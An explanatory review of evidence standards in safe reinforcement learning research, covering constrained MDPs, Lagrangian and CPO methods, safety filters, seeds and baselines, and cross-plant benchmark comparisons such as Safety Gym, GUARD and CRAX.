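# Baselines, simulation and the strength of evidence in safe reinforcement learning research

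## How a safe reinforcement learning paper supports its claim

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward that depends on what happened, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. In safe reinforcement learning (safe RL), the program must also keep within stated safety constraints, such as a maximum tilt for a drone. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) report in *Safe Learning in Robotics* that the field grew from tens of publications to more than a thousand within a few years.

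Control engineers call the system they control the plant. It can be a physical quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), a building's heating system, or a simulation of either. The rule that turns sensor readings into motor commands is called a policy in reinforcement learning and a controller in control engineering, and Brunke and colleagues use the two words interchangeably. Control theory starts from a mathematical model of the plant and derives guarantees for known operating conditions, while reinforcement learning starts from data. Starting from data helps with plants that nobody has modelled well but makes guarantees hard to obtain. In learning-based control, engineers combine the two approaches and learn part of the model or part of the controller from data.

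A modern policy is usually a neural network with thousands of parameters, and nobody can tell from them whether the policy will fly a drone into a wall. Researchers who claim that their method is safe therefore have to run it and count the failures, prove a theorem about it, or do both.

### Reward, cost and the cost limit

Researchers count unsafe events with a second score, separate from the reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued for this separation in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and built Safety Gym, a set of simulated rooms in which a robot has to reach goals without entering danger zones or knocking over vases. The robot earns reward for progress towards the goal. By default, it also incurs a cost of 1 at every time step in which it does something unsafe, and 0 otherwise. The designer, not the simulator, sets the cost limit, which is the highest average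 cost per episode (one attempt from start to finish) that the designer will tolerate.

The standard formal version of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state of the plant and the present action. Among all policies π, the task is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R(π) is the total reward that π earns in an average episode, J_C(π) is its average total cost, and d is the cost limit. Many authors also give less weight to rewards and costs that come later in the episode.

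Because the limit applies to the average cost across episodes, a policy can meet it and still take many unsafe steps in some episodes. With d = 25, a policy that takes 25 unsafe steps in every episode meets the limit, and so does one that takes none in nine episodes out of ten and 250 in the tenth. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) list stricter constraints, including some that cap the total cost with a required probability and others that apply at each step. They found that most CMDP methods use the cumulative cost instead.

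### Four ways of keeping a policy within its limits

The obvious approach, subtracting the cost times a fixed weight from the reward, is hard to get right. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried it in *Constrained Policy Optimization* on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. The robot incurred very high costs with a weight of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a weight of 5.

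A Lagrangian method lets the weight adjust itself. It replaces the constrained problem with a single score,

J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d),

in which the multiplier λ is the current price of cost. Training alternates between two steps. An ordinary RL algorithm improves the policy on this score, and then λ changes according to how far the policy is from the limit:

new λ = max(0, old λ + η (J_C(π) − d)),

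where η is a small step size. Suppose the limit is 25, η is 0.01 and the policy currently costs 40 per episode. The multiplier rises by 0.15 and unsafe behaviour becomes more expensive. If the cost later drops to 15, the multiplier falls by 0.10 and the policy can afford to take more risks. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out the weakness of this rule: the multiplier responds to violations that have piled up, so the cost can swing back and forth across the limit (a variant from industrial control, the PID update, aims to damp the swings). Achiam and colleagues add that even in theory only the policy at the end of training meets the limit, with no promise about the policies before it.

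At every update, the paper's own algorithm, constrained policy optimization (CPO), searches among policies close to the current one for the policy with the most reward whose estimated cost stays within the limit. This is meant to keep every policy during training at or near the limit, and a theoretical bound caps how far a single update can exceed it.

Model predictive control (MPC) is an alternative from classical control. The controller uses a model of the plant to plan a short sequence of actions that performs well and satisfies the constraints. It carries out only the first action, observes the new state, and plans again. Because the constraints are part of the planning problem, the controller does not have to break them to learn about them. But if the model is wrong, the plan can be wrong too, and engineers who leave large margins for error usually get a cautious, slow controller.

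A safety filter sits between any controller and the motors. It searches for the action closest to the controller's output that keeps the system inside a safe set of states, and leaves the output unchanged if it is already acceptable. Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues (2026), in *CALOS*, built one for a simulated quadrotor. The learned policy outputs torques, and the filter makes the smallest correction that keeps the predicted roll and pitch within 60 degrees and makes the drone's tilt error and rotation decay. Brunke and colleagues describe a known drawback of filters. The policy and filter usually work separately, so the policy may keep choosing actions that would violate a constraint, which hurts performance.

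### Baselines, hyperparameters and seeds

Researchers judge a new method by comparing it with a baseline, an existing method run on the same task. Both methods have hyperparameters, which are settings researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate or network size. The step size η above and the starting value of λ are both hyperparameters.

Two training runs can produce different results even when every setting is the same. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare an algorithm with fixed settings to a subspecies of laboratory rat, and each training run to one animal. The runs differ because the neural network starts from random values and each run then collects different experience. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices. To reproduce *SB-TRPO* (2025), a method for training under hard constraints, the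 user types a seed, such as 2000, into the training command. Its full benchmark uses five seeds. Ray and colleagues used three per environment, Achiam and colleagues five or ten, and Spoor and colleagues ten.

### An invented paper

In an invented example, a paper's main result is that method A has 60% fewer violations than PPO on a simulated quadrotor, across five seeds. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a standard RL algorithm without constraints. The authors trained each method five times, flew the resulting policies in the simulator, and counted the time steps in which the drone tilted too far. PPO averaged ten such steps per episode and method A averaged four.

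Cesareo and colleagues, for example, tested their filter in one simulator on one quadrotor. They compared it mainly with plain PPO and reported a 55–60% lower tracking error and no tilt violations on the trajectory used in training. They did not report how many seeds they used.

"Cuts violations" could mean that the finished policy commits fewer violations or that fewer happen during training, while the policy is still learning. The invented paper makes the first claim, since it counts violations after training. Ray and colleagues measure the two separately, using the average cost of the final policy for the first and the total cost of the training run divided by the number of steps for the second. The results can differ. The Lagrangian baseline of Achiam and colleagues usually ended within the limit, but its cost spiked during training on the four-legged robot. Such a spike is harmless in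 a simulator, but if a robot were learning in a factory, it could damage the robot or injure a worker.

Some papers instead claim to prove that, under stated assumptions, the plant never leaves the safe set. In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026), the learner may only choose from a finite list of controllers, each certified to keep the quadcopter within safe bounds. The theorem applies whichever controllers the learner chooses, during or after training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that using a safety filter during training does not reduce final performance compared with training directly under hard constraints.

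Brunke and colleagues grade safety, from weakest to strongest, by whether a method merely encourages its constraints, satisfies them with a stated probability, or always satisfies them. Methods based on constrained Markov decision processes, including Constrained Policy Optimization, belong to the weakest grade. A guarantee of the strongest grade holds only if its assumptions do. Cesareo and colleagues did not offer a full safety proof, but their drone tests give a small example of why such assumptions matter. Their solver found a torque that satisfied all its constraints at every step of every test. When the drone started far from its intended path, it still tilted to 99.9 degrees, because the 60-degree limit applied to the tilt the filter predicted one step ahead.

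### What a reader has to accept

A reader has to accept six further claims to conclude from the invented headline that method A is safer. Methodologists have names for most of them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) separates statistical conclusion validity (is there really an effect?), internal validity (did the supposed cause produce it?), construct validity (does the measure capture what it should?) and external validity (where else does the result hold?). Answering one of these questions well does not answer the others.

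The difference between the methods must not be due to chance. Suppose PPO's five runs averaged 2, 3, 4, 5 and 36 violations per episode. The mean is ten, as in the headline result, but one bad run produces the whole gap. Without it, PPO averages 3.5, fewer than method A. A small number of runs can also miss rare failures. Patterson and colleagues found that a well-known algorithm failed badly in roughly one run in twenty on a simple task. At that rate, ten runs would miss the problem about 60% of the time, and five runs would miss it more than 75% of the time.

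The difference must also come from the method, not from unequal tuning effort. The inventors of method A have spent months tuning it and perhaps an afternoon tuning PPO. Patterson and colleagues call this the designer's curse. In their example, a freely available algorithm looked far worse than a simple rival when run with settings from another task, but improved greatly once they retuned it. Authors can reduce this bias. Achiam and colleagues coded their own Lagrangian baseline and gave it the same kind of policy update as CPO, so the two methods differed mainly in how they handled the multiplier.

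The choice of PPO as a baseline raises a further problem, which doesn't fit neatly into any of the four kinds of validity. PPO's reward contains no information about safety violations, so an algorithm that takes them into account is almost certain to commit fewer. Ray and colleagues included PPO in their benchmark to show that the tasks were not trivially safe, and it is a very weak baseline for judging a safety method. A stronger baseline can change the conclusion, as the results of Cesareo and colleagues show. From a distant starting point, the exact version of their filter had 3,069 episodes with a roll violation, against 4,096 for PPO. (They describe the test as 200 episodes; 4,096 is the number of simulations they ran in parallel for training.) A simpler filter that only limits tilt, which they included as a comparison, had 1,122. It also had the smallest maximum roll of all six variants,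 though it tracked the training trajectory slightly less accurately than the new filter.

The count of violations also has to reflect how safe the policy is. A step at 61 degrees counts the same as a step upside down. In the same test, the approximate version of the filter had the same number of violating episodes as PPO, but its worst roll was 71.5 degrees against PPO's 116.9. A reader who saw only the count would conclude that the filter did nothing. A percentage reduction in violations can instead overstate safety. If the cost limit in the invented paper were two steps per episode, method A would break it with four, and under the ranking rule of Ray and colleagues, every policy that breaks the limit ranks below every policy that meets it.

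Even if all this holds for the simulated quadrotor, the reader must still believe that it holds for other systems, such as a heavier drone, a car or a robot arm. Rankings often change even between similar tasks. Spoor and colleagues compared ways of setting the multiplier on eight simulated tasks and found that the ranking changed with the task and, within one task, with the cost limit. The exact filter of Cesareo and colleagues went from no violating episodes to thousands when the starting position changed, even though the drone and trajectory stayed the same.

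The last form of evidence is a test on hardware. A physical quadrotor has sensor noise, delays, worn propellers and gusts of wind, which a simulator reproduces imperfectly if at all. Gu and colleagues observed in their review that most applications of reinforcement learning were only simulations. Cesareo and colleagues leave the transfer to a physical drone for future work, but Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) carried it out in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*. They trained an obstacle-avoiding policy with a Lagrangian-type method in one simulator, moved it to a second, and then flew it on a physical quadrotor without further training.

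## Where safety methods are tested: numerical examples, simulators and single plants

Two published counts give a rough idea of how often researchers test their methods on a physical plant. Both are several years old, and neither covers the whole field.

In a 2021 review, Brunke and colleagues sorted experiments into three kinds. An abstract numerical example is a set of equations that need not describe any real machine. A robot simulation often runs on a physics engine, software that computes how bodies move and collide. A real-world experiment uses a physical robot. Researchers who learn the unknown part of a plant's behaviour and build a controller around it relied heavily on numerical examples. Safe RL researchers mostly used simulations, though grid worlds, in which a program moves between squares on a board, were also common. Researchers who certify learned controllers, for instance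 with a safety filter, also worked mostly in simulation but ran the largest share of real-world experiments.

RL's need for data probably explains part of this pattern. When Brunke and colleagues trained RL controllers to balance a pole on a simulated cart, each used more than nine hours of simulated experience. Their MPC controller for a simulated quadrotor used 80 seconds of data to correct a wrong model of the drone. The tasks differ, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but few laboratories would let a physical machine learn by trial and error for nine hours and reset it after every violation.

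This count comes from a small sample that the reviewers picked by hand to explain the main approaches in robotics, not to represent all published research. Their summary table lists 84 works, while they put the safe RL literature alone at more than a thousand publications. The three categories also don't show how many robots a team used or how long it ran them.

The tasks in the same table were narrow. In all 28 works on learning uncertain dynamics, the controller either held the plant steady or made it follow a path. All five works listed under constrained Markov decision processes used navigation tasks, and three also used legged locomotion. Brunke and colleagues considered much of the work in that category confined to naive simulated tasks. They also found that only a minority of researchers had released their code, although sharing was more common in RL. Without the code, other researchers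 have to reimplement a method before they can try it on a second plant.

The other count comes from Wang and Hong's 2020 review of RL for building control, which found that only 11% of studies had applied the controller in a real building. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues still cite that figure in their 2026 paper on heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC), *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*. The figure covers RL in general, not safe RL, so it doesn't measure how often researchers have tested safety claims in buildings. Field trials may measure energy use and comfort without counting violations.

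The share has not necessarily risen since, because testing a heating and cooling controller properly takes at least a winter and a summer, and simulators have become easier to obtain. *SINERGYM* (2024), for example, describes Sinergym, a virtual testbed for RL in buildings. Such tools help researchers prepare field trials, but also make it easier to publish without running one.

### The usual test beds

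The cart-pole is a cart on a straight track with a pole hinged to it. The controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. Four numbers describe the state: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and turning speed. A typical safety constraint keeps the cart within a certain stretch of track. The planar quadrotor is only slightly more complicated. This drone moves in a single vertical plane, so it can tilt about only one axis.

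Safe RL researchers often use Safety Gym, the simulated rooms that Ray and colleagues built. The user picks a robot (a simple point-like vehicle, a small car or a four-legged machine) and one of three tasks. In Goal, the robot travels to a marked spot, which then moves elsewhere. In Button, it presses the right button out of several. In Push, it moves a box to a target. The user then adds things to avoid. Hazards are zones on the floor that the robot can enter, but entering one counts as a safety violation. Pillars stay where they are, vases slide when bumped, and gremlins move around on their own. Pressing a wrong button can also count as a violation.

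Ji and colleagues released a successor, Safety-Gymnasium, in 2023. It adds tasks with several robots and tasks in which a robot has to run as fast as it can without exceeding a speed limit.

These simulated rooms are more complex than a cart-pole but not much closer to a factory floor. Brunke and colleagues note that many RL environments, including those with a physics engine, do not represent existing robots. Many are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. They also leave out variation in the surroundings.

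In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a safety filter that needs no model of the plant while it runs. They compared it with a standard filter that plans ahead using a model, on three simulated plants: a cart-pole, four connected water tanks and a double integrator, the textbook model of an object that moves along a line when pushed. They leave deployment on physical platforms to future work. Introducing a method through simulations is normal in control engineering, and using three plants is better than using one.

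The extra plants matter because the cart-pole results alone would favour the learned filter, whereas the water-tank results give little reason to choose it. On the cart-pole, Yin and colleagues had the controller follow a moving target while they added disturbances to its commands. At the second-highest level of disturbance, the model-based filter let the system break its constraints in 68% of time steps, while the learned filter allowed no violations. At the highest level, the model-based filter found no solution. On the water tanks, both filters prevented every violation in all six test conditions, and the model-based filter changed the controller's commands less in five of the six.

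### Why one plant is a sample of one

Researchers who test on a single plant often report results from several seeds. The error bars in their plots show how much the result varies when the same method learns to control that plant again, but not how much it varies between plants, so they can make the result look better supported than it is.

A simple statistical model separates the two. Let D be the advantage of method A over method B, in violations avoided per episode, on plant i in training run j:

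D_ij = μ + p_i + e_ij.

Here μ is the average advantage over all the plants we care about, p_i is the amount by which plant i departs from that average, and e_ij is the luck of the individual run. Suppose p varies between plants with variance τ² and e varies between runs with variance σ². A researcher who tests n plants with k runs on each then estimates μ with a variance of

τ²/n + σ²/(nk).

Adding seeds increases k, which shrinks only the σ² term. If τ and σ are both 3 violations per episode, the standard error is about 3.3 with one plant and five runs, and still about 3.0 with one plant and a hundred runs. With five plants and one run on each, also five runs in total, it falls to 1.9. A researcher with one plant also cannot estimate τ, so the paper's error bars leave it out.

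Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes that researchers draw their plants at random. In practice they use plants for which a simulator or good data already exists. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues use one of ten air-handling units in a teaching building in British Columbia as their running example. They chose the building partly for its years of archived data and its high energy use compared with other buildings on the campus. A building that uses a lot of energy may have more to gain from a new controller than a typical one.

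Tests on a single air-handling unit are enough for an engineer who only wants to control that unit, but they don't support a claim in a paper's abstract that the method is safer in general.

### The same methods on nine robots

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) is one of the broader comparisons of safe RL methods across different plants. It extends Safety Gym, which had no drones or robot arms, and compares seven safe RL methods with TRPO, a standard algorithm without constraints. All seven methods date from 2022 or earlier, so the results are too old for choosing an algorithm today. They are still useful for seeing how much depends on the robot, because *GUARD* builds every method on top of TRPO with the same network size and training procedure.

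Three of the seven are Lagrangian or closely related methods, and two are CPO and a variant of it. The other two correct the policy's actions before the robot carries them out, as a safety filter does. One of these, the safety layer, uses a learned linear approximation to estimate how each action changes the cost.

The table gives the average cost per episode at the end of training on the Goal task with eight fixed hazards. The last column names the method with the lowest cost out of all seven, including those without their own column.

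| Robot | TRPO (no constraint) | Lagrangian | CPO | Safety layer | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 7.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 | Lagrangian with a separate multiplier for each state |
| Swimmer | 11.4 | 4.3 | 9.2 | 4.4 | Lagrangian |
| Ant (four legs) | 8.0 | 2.8 | 8.1 | 46.0 | Lagrangian |
| Walker (two legs) | 9.8 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 12.7 | Lagrangian |
| Humanoid | 8.2 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 10.1 | CPO |
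| Hopper (one leg) | 7.3 | 6.4 | 8.1 | 8.9 | Lagrangian with a separate multiplier for each state |
| Arm with 3 joints | 23.9 | 2.1 | 22.1 | 0.5 | Safety layer |
| Arm with 6 joints | 15.0 | 6.9 | 13.0 | 14.2 | Interior-point method (a penalty that grows near the limit) |
| Drone | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | Safety layer |

Five different methods are each the safest on at least one robot. The safety layer's results vary most. A paper that tested it only on the drone could have reported an 88% reduction in cost, but on the Ant its cost was nearly six times that of an algorithm that ignores safety. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the linear approximation, which works for simple robots but becomes inaccurate when cost depends on actions in a strongly nonlinear way.

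Results from one plant may not carry over even to a similar one. The safety layer cut the cost by 98% on the robot arm with three joints, but by only about 6% on the arm with six. A reader could not have predicted such changes from the robot's complexity alone. As robots became more complex, Zhao and colleagues found no trend in reward and cost that held across the families of methods.

Changing the obstacles can affect the results as much as changing the robot. On the three-jointed arm, CPO reduced the cost by only 7% compared with TRPO when the hazards were fixed, but by 57% when they were replaced with "ghosts", which drift towards the robot.

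The plain Lagrangian method was the only one of the seven with a lower cost than TRPO on all nine robots, which a test on one plant could not have shown. But on the three-jointed arm it earned less than a third of TRPO's reward. Ray and colleagues had already seen Lagrangian methods reduce both cost and reward on their four-legged robot.

The exact numbers are not very reliable. Zhao and colleagues averaged each result over only two seeds, so small gaps, such as those between the best methods on the Hopper, are not meaningful. They also list only one set of hand-tuned hyperparameters for each method, and a method that did badly on one robot might have done better with settings chosen for that robot. But neither problem is likely to explain the difference between an 88% reduction and a sixfold increase.

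### The same algorithms outside robotics

All nine of those robots are simulated in the same physics engine and perform similar tasks. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) instead tests eight existing safe RL algorithms, including CPO and several Lagrangian methods, on industrial planning problems. In one, the policy switches five power generators on and off over 24 hours to meet demand, without changing their output too quickly or restarting them too soon. In others, it manages stock in a supply chain, schedules compressor maintenance, or blends raw materials into products that must meet quality limits. The cost counts broken constraints, such as an overfull store or a missed maintenance deadline.

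Most of these problems are deterministic and small enough for a conventional optimisation program to find the best solution that respects every constraint, which is usually not possible in robot simulations. The authors could therefore measure how far each policy fell short of the optimum, as well as compare the policies with each other.

They called a problem solved to "reasonable optimality" if at least one algorithm came within 35% of the best possible reward and kept its violations below 25. By this fairly generous standard, the algorithms solved five of the eight environments in the main comparison, and two of those five were versions of the same maintenance problem. The algorithms failed on blending and on two versions of a factory-scheduling problem.

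Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that the reason is how the plants respond to small changes. RL algorithms of this kind improve a policy through many small adjustments. In most robot simulations, a slightly stronger push produces a slightly different movement, but in a factory schedule, a slightly larger batch can use up material that a later task needs and make the rest of the plan impossible. The algorithm then gets little useful information about how to change the policy. A researcher who has worked only with carts and drones might never encounter this problem.

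The best algorithm again depended on the problem. The authors compared algorithms by varying the relative weights of reward and safety and finding which one performed best over most of that range. Five of the eight algorithms were best, or tied for best, in at least one environment, but CPO was not among them. A Lagrangian version of TRPO did best overall, winning in three environments. It is the same type of method as the one that lowered the cost on all nine robots in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues. Agreement between such different sets of plants is better evidence for a method than another dozen seeds on one of them. Even so, the Lagrangian version of TRPO kept its violations under the threshold in only five of the eight environments.

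### The case for simple, shared plants

It would be easy to conclude that researchers should stop using cart-poles. Most of them have good reasons not to.

Researchers often test on small problems because larger experiments take so much computing time. For their main results, Zhao and colleagues trained eight algorithms on 45 combinations of robot, task and obstacle, with two seeds each, for a total of 720 runs. A run took about seven hours for most robots and about 60 hours for the Ant and the Walker. On a single machine, the runs would take roughly 13,500 hours, or a year and a half. Almost no laboratory could do the same with physical robots. A doctoral student can repeat someone else's cart-pole experiment, and so find errors in it, without a large computing budget.

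Shared plants also make it possible to compare methods. If every group tests on its own robot, nobody can tell whether a better result comes from the method or from an easier robot. Brunke and colleagues noted in 2021 that researchers evaluated their methods in very different ways. They called for environments simple enough for people to adopt and realistic enough to represent actual robots. To meet that need, they built safe-control-gym, a suite with a cart-pole and a quadrotor.

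Simple plants are also good at exposing failure. When a method breaks its constraints on a cart-pole, researchers can work out what went wrong from four state variables, which is much harder with a humanoid. A failure on a cart-pole should worry anyone who plans to use the method on a more complicated plant. Success is weaker evidence, because a cart-pole lacks many of the features that make other plants difficult to control.

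Researchers can easily get more out of a shared simulator by varying the test conditions. The suite of Brunke and colleagues lets users change the plant's mass and starting position and add disturbances, so they can test on many slightly different quadrotors instead of one. Changing the starting position alone exposed a weakness in the quadrotor filter of Cesareo and colleagues. Such tests still cover only similar systems, and any error in the physics engine affects all of them.

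## Comparing a new algorithm with other safe learning algorithms

How good a method looks depends on the methods it is compared with as well as on the plant. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues reported that CPO kept to its cost limit better than a Lagrangian method did. Two years later, Achiam and two others ran a larger comparison on Safety Gym and found the reverse.

### The rivals in the original CPO paper

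Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with three alternatives. They included TRPO, which ignores cost, to check that the most rewarding behaviour broke the limits. They tried fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50 to see whether a constant weight on cost could replace the constraint. The main comparison was with their own Lagrangian method.

These experiments used five combinations of robot and task. In Circle, a robot runs around a wide circle with a narrower safe zone, and in Gather, it collects apples and avoids bombs. A simple point robot and a four-legged robot did both tasks, while a humanoid did only Circle.

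"Constrained Policy Optimization" compares CPO with a Lagrangian method that uses the same kind of policy update. It tests only two step sizes for the Lagrange multiplier, 0.001 and 0.01, and reports results for the larger one because it worked better. The paper acknowledges that this setting matters, since the multiplier rises too slowly to enforce the limit if the step is too small, and the policy becomes overcautious if it is too large. With only two values tested, a reader cannot tell whether a third would have removed the spike in cost that counted against the Lagrangian method on the four-legged robot.

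In four of the five combinations, they also judged the methods on a modified cost. They trained a second neural network to predict how likely the robot was to enter an unsafe state soon, and added this probability to the ordinary cost. A policy that keeps the sum below the limit keeps the ordinary cost further below it. By this measure, CPO stayed close to the limit throughout training.

### The same algorithms on Safety Gym

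Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms: PPO, TRPO, a Lagrangian version of each, and CPO. They used 18 environments, which combined three robots, three tasks and two densities of obstacles. They trained each algorithm with three seeds in each environment, for a total of 270 training runs. The point and car robots trained for 10 million steps and the four-legged robot for 100 million. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps and the cost limit was 25, so a policy could spend an average of 2.5% of its time acting unsafely.

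Rewards and costs vary widely between environments, so Ray and colleagues expressed each result relative to PPO before averaging. They calculated the violation of the limit as

max(0, J_C − 25) / (J_C of PPO − 25).

If the cost limit is 25 per episode, PPO's cost is 65 and another algorithm's is 45, the other algorithm exceeds the limit by 20 and PPO by 40, so the other algorithm scores 20/40, or 0.5. Any cost below the limit scores zero, so a very low cost in one environment cannot offset a violation in another.

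| Algorithm | Reward | Violation at the end of training | Cost per step during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO exceeded the cost limit, and its excess was 59% as large as that of PPO, which was trained without the constraint. The Lagrangian methods' excess was only 2–3% as large as PPO's. These methods also incurred less than half of CPO's cost during training, when CPO should have had the advantage.

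Rewards are only comparable at similar costs, because a robot that drives through danger zones reaches more goals. CPO earned far more reward, but it exceeded the cost limit of 25 that Ray and colleagues gave every constrained algorithm. They could have lowered CPO's internal limit until its actual cost fell to 25, and then compared rewards.

The Lagrangian methods kept violation low but lost much of the reward. On the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned essentially no reward and TRPO-Lagrangian about 5% of PPO's. A robot that has not learned to get anywhere seldom runs into a hazard, so its low violation is not much of an achievement. The comparison on the point robot is more useful. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 57% of PPO's reward there with about 1% of its violation, while CPO matched PPO's reward with 35% of its violation.

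Ray and colleagues wrote that their result contradicted the 2017 paper. They blamed approximation errors in CPO and inferred that the new environments were harder than those in earlier tests. Their version of CPO also lacked the network that predicted unsafe states, so it had no safety margin. That probably explains only part of the reversal, because CPO came close to meeting its limit in the original experiments even without the network. Ray and colleagues also tuned all the algorithms by hand and warned that none of the results showed the best an algorithm could do.

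Still, this is better evidence than the original comparison. It covers more environments, and the gap in violations is too large to attribute to having only three seeds. Any bias Achiam had would presumably have favoured CPO.

Later studies have had mixed results. Zhao and colleagues also found Lagrangian methods the safest overall, followed by methods based on CPO, which kept more of the reward. In *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023), CPO earned the highest reward in two of five tasks. The Lagrangian multipliers in that study changed slowly and erratically, which made the point robot too cautious in the Circle task and made the four-legged robot slower to meet its limit. Both tasks came from the original CPO paper. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), Ji and colleagues called the Lagrangian method dependable but limited. They found that the family of algorithms that includes CPO did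 worse on reward in speed-limit tasks and better in navigation tasks.

So the Lagrangian method does not always win, but it wins often enough that researchers who propose a new algorithm should include it in their comparisons. Some of the literature still follows the older ranking. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) presents CPO as an improvement on the basic Lagrangian method, even though it quotes Ray and colleagues on another point. A newcomer who relied on this survey could easily choose CPO as the only serious baseline.

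### A better rule for the multiplier

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, set out to improve the simple Lagrangian method rather than replace it, using an idea from industrial control. A PID controller, such as one that regulates the temperature of an oven, combines three terms. The proportional term depends on the present error, the integral term on the accumulated past error, and the derivative term on how quickly the error is changing.

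In the ordinary Lagrangian method, the multiplier is a running total of past errors, scaled by the step size. That is integral control and nothing else. An invented example with a cost limit of 25 shows why this causes trouble. Suppose the cost falls from 45 back to the limit over four updates:

| Update | Cost | Excess over limit | Multiplier, integral only | Multiplier, integral and proportional |
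|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 40 | 15 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 30 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 25 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With integral control alone, the multiplier keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling quickly. It peaks just as the cost reaches the limit, when the policy needs no further correction. The large multiplier then pushes the cost well below the limit and takes many updates to come down. By the time it does, the policy is taking risks again and the cost rises back above the limit. The multiplier trails the cost by a quarter of a cycle.

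Stooke and colleagues replaced this rule with

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Here Δ is the cost minus the limit, I is the running total of Δ (which cannot go below zero), and ∂ is the increase in cost since the previous update, or zero if the cost fell. The three K values are hyperparameters that weight the terms. When K_P and K_D are zero, the rule is the ordinary Lagrangian method.

The last column of the table adds a proportional term, with K_P = 0.02 and K_I = 0.01. The multiplier jumps as soon as the policy breaks the limit, then starts to fall while the cost is still too high, which gives the policy time to settle. (In a real run, the costs would also change in response to the multiplier.) The derivative term can act even earlier. If the cost rises from 10 to 20, the policy is still within the limit, but with K_D = 0.05 this term adds 0.5 to the multiplier. It ignores falls in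 cost, so it never responds to a safer policy by allowing more risk.

The mathematics of a simplified problem supports this intuition. Let x stand for the policy's parameters and g for the excess cost. If both the parameters and the multiplier change continuously, the ordinary method obeys

ẍ + A ẋ + α g ∇g = 0,

where α is the multiplier's learning rate and the dots denote rates of change. This resembles the equation for a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the policy back towards the limit and A acts as friction. If there is too little friction, the weight bounces. Proportional control with strength β replaces A with A + β ∇g∇gᵀ, and the added matrix can create friction but never remove it. The analysis leaves out the noise in real cost estimates, so the method still needed an experimental test.

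Stooke and colleagues added their rule to PPO and tested it on Safety Gym, averaging four runs at each setting. They varied K_I over several orders of magnitude for both the ordinary method and the version with proportional control. On the four-legged robot's harder Goal task, the ordinary method stopped oscillating when K_I was large, but it earned less reward. In a related task, they traced the lower reward to a multiplier that swung between extremes. With proportional control, the oscillations largely disappeared once K_I was above 0.0001, and rewards stayed fairly high until K_I reached about 0.1.

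This answers the question left open by the two step sizes in the CPO paper. A faster multiplier can remove the spikes, but it lowers reward. The comparison is also a good example of how to test a new method against an old one, because the paper searches the old method's most important setting as thoroughly for the baseline as for its own version. Readers can therefore see the best trade-off the old method could achieve.

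Their claim to have beaten the results of Ray and colleagues is weaker because they used a network with memory, chose the PID settings by hand and, in the main experiment, set the cost limit at 50 instead of 25. Spoor and colleagues have since found that rankings can change with the cost limit.

### The rivals in 2026

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, made such comparisons much faster. Their simulator runs entirely on a graphics processor and is up to about 180 times as fast as Safety-Gymnasium. They used it to compare seven safe RL methods and plain PPO on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Each method trained for 500 million steps with ten seeds, and the cost limit was again 25. They coded every method themselves but had no new algorithm to promote.

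Besides PPO-Lagrangian and its PID version, the comparison included a fixed-penalty method, which subtracts the cost from the reward with a weight of 1, and four other algorithms. FOCOPS (2020) restricts how far each update can move the policy, as does CPO, which was not in the comparison. CRPO (2021) improves reward when the policy is within the cost limit and reduces cost when it is not. P3O (2022) uses a penalty that grows as long as the policy breaks the limit. Sauté (2022) gives the policy its remaining cost budget as an input.

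In the table, a method wins a case (one task at one level) if it earns the most reward among the methods that meet the limit.

| Method | Wins out of 24 | Cases within the cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% |
| PPO (no constraint) | 2 | 12% |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 1 | 79% |
| Fixed penalty | 1 | 50% |
| Sauté | 1 | 25% |

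The old PPO-Lagrangian method met the limit more often than any other, missing only once, with a cost of 25.3. The PID version missed five times, but always with costs between 25.2 and 26.5, so the percentages overstate the difference between the two methods. FOCOPS and P3O had some larger misses, with costs up to 32.5 and 29.0 respectively.

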